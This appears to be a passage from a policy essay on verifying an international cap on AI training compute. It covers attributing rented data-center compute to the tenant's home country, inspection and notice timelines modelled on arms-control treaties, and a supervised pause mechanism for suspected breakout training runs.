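An innocent developer that fears a cut-off will speed up its run, copy checkpoints to China and perhaps use a local company to hide its identity. A developer planning a breakout would do the same. If Washington treats these actions as evidence of cheating, its own threats will produce false alarms. It would do better to specify in any threat which conduct would lead to a suspension, and to promise that declared runs below the cap can continue.

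### Treaty terms that would change the choice

The treaty could count rented compute toward the cap of the country where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A ByteDance run in Johor would then count as Chinese, regardless of who owned the chips. Operators would report each large tenant's chip-hours to inspectors. Even at theoretical peak speed, 36,000 B200s can do only 2.1 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 30 days, so inspectors reading monthly reports would learn of the cluster's use before a run could pass a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁶. With 8-bit arithmetic, a run could pass the cap in 18 days, so reports every two weeks would be safer. Countries that host the data centers would have to agree to the reporting, or Washington would have to make reporting a condition of chip exports.

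The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, takes a different approach in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft would limit the number of operations used in training and gather AI chips in facilities that inspectors monitor. If inspectors can see what the chips are doing, the tenant's nationality matters less. But this approach would work for a cluster in Johor only if Malaysia accepted the inspectors.

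American developers don't rent from Chinese operators, so a rule on rented compute would in practice restrict only China. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to rented chips below the cap. This guarantee would give Chinese firms a reason to stay in foreign data centers, where others can watch them. It would also make a cut-off a suspension of the treaty rather than retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act), and so raise the burden of proof. American negotiators might still accept, because the United States would lose both information and leverage if Chinese firms left.

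**Notice and inspection.** The 90 days BIS gave existing operators would cover half of the 179-day run. WilmerHale notes that the November rule also gave shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive. Such periods suit a trade rule but are far too long for a suspected breakout. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a faster model. A member can demand an inspection, and the team can arrive on as little as 12 hours' notice. But no member has requested one, which suggests that governments find it hard to accuse each other formally even when a treaty allows it.

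Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint could lead to about 35 days of talks and then 30 days at the United Nations Security Council. Sanctions would then return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the final stage in 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The full 65 days would take up more than a third of the example run. An AI treaty could use the same process with shorter periods and require the run to stop in the meantime.

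Under a **supervised wind-down**, either government could request a pause of, say, 14 days. The developer would save a checkpoint and stop the run while inspectors watched, and the operator would preserve its records. Renting 36,000 B200s for the length of the pause would cost about $22 million. If the inspectors found nothing, the accusing government would pay that rent, which would discourage careless accusations. If they found a breach, the operator would keep the cluster closed until the two governments agreed on what to do with the model.

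The developer might have sent a copy home before the pause, so the treaty would also have to forbid the developer from continuing the run anywhere else. Inspectors would need access to the largest clusters in China to check that. Beijing might refuse, but its refusal would give Washington a better reason to extend the suspension than the informant's original tip.
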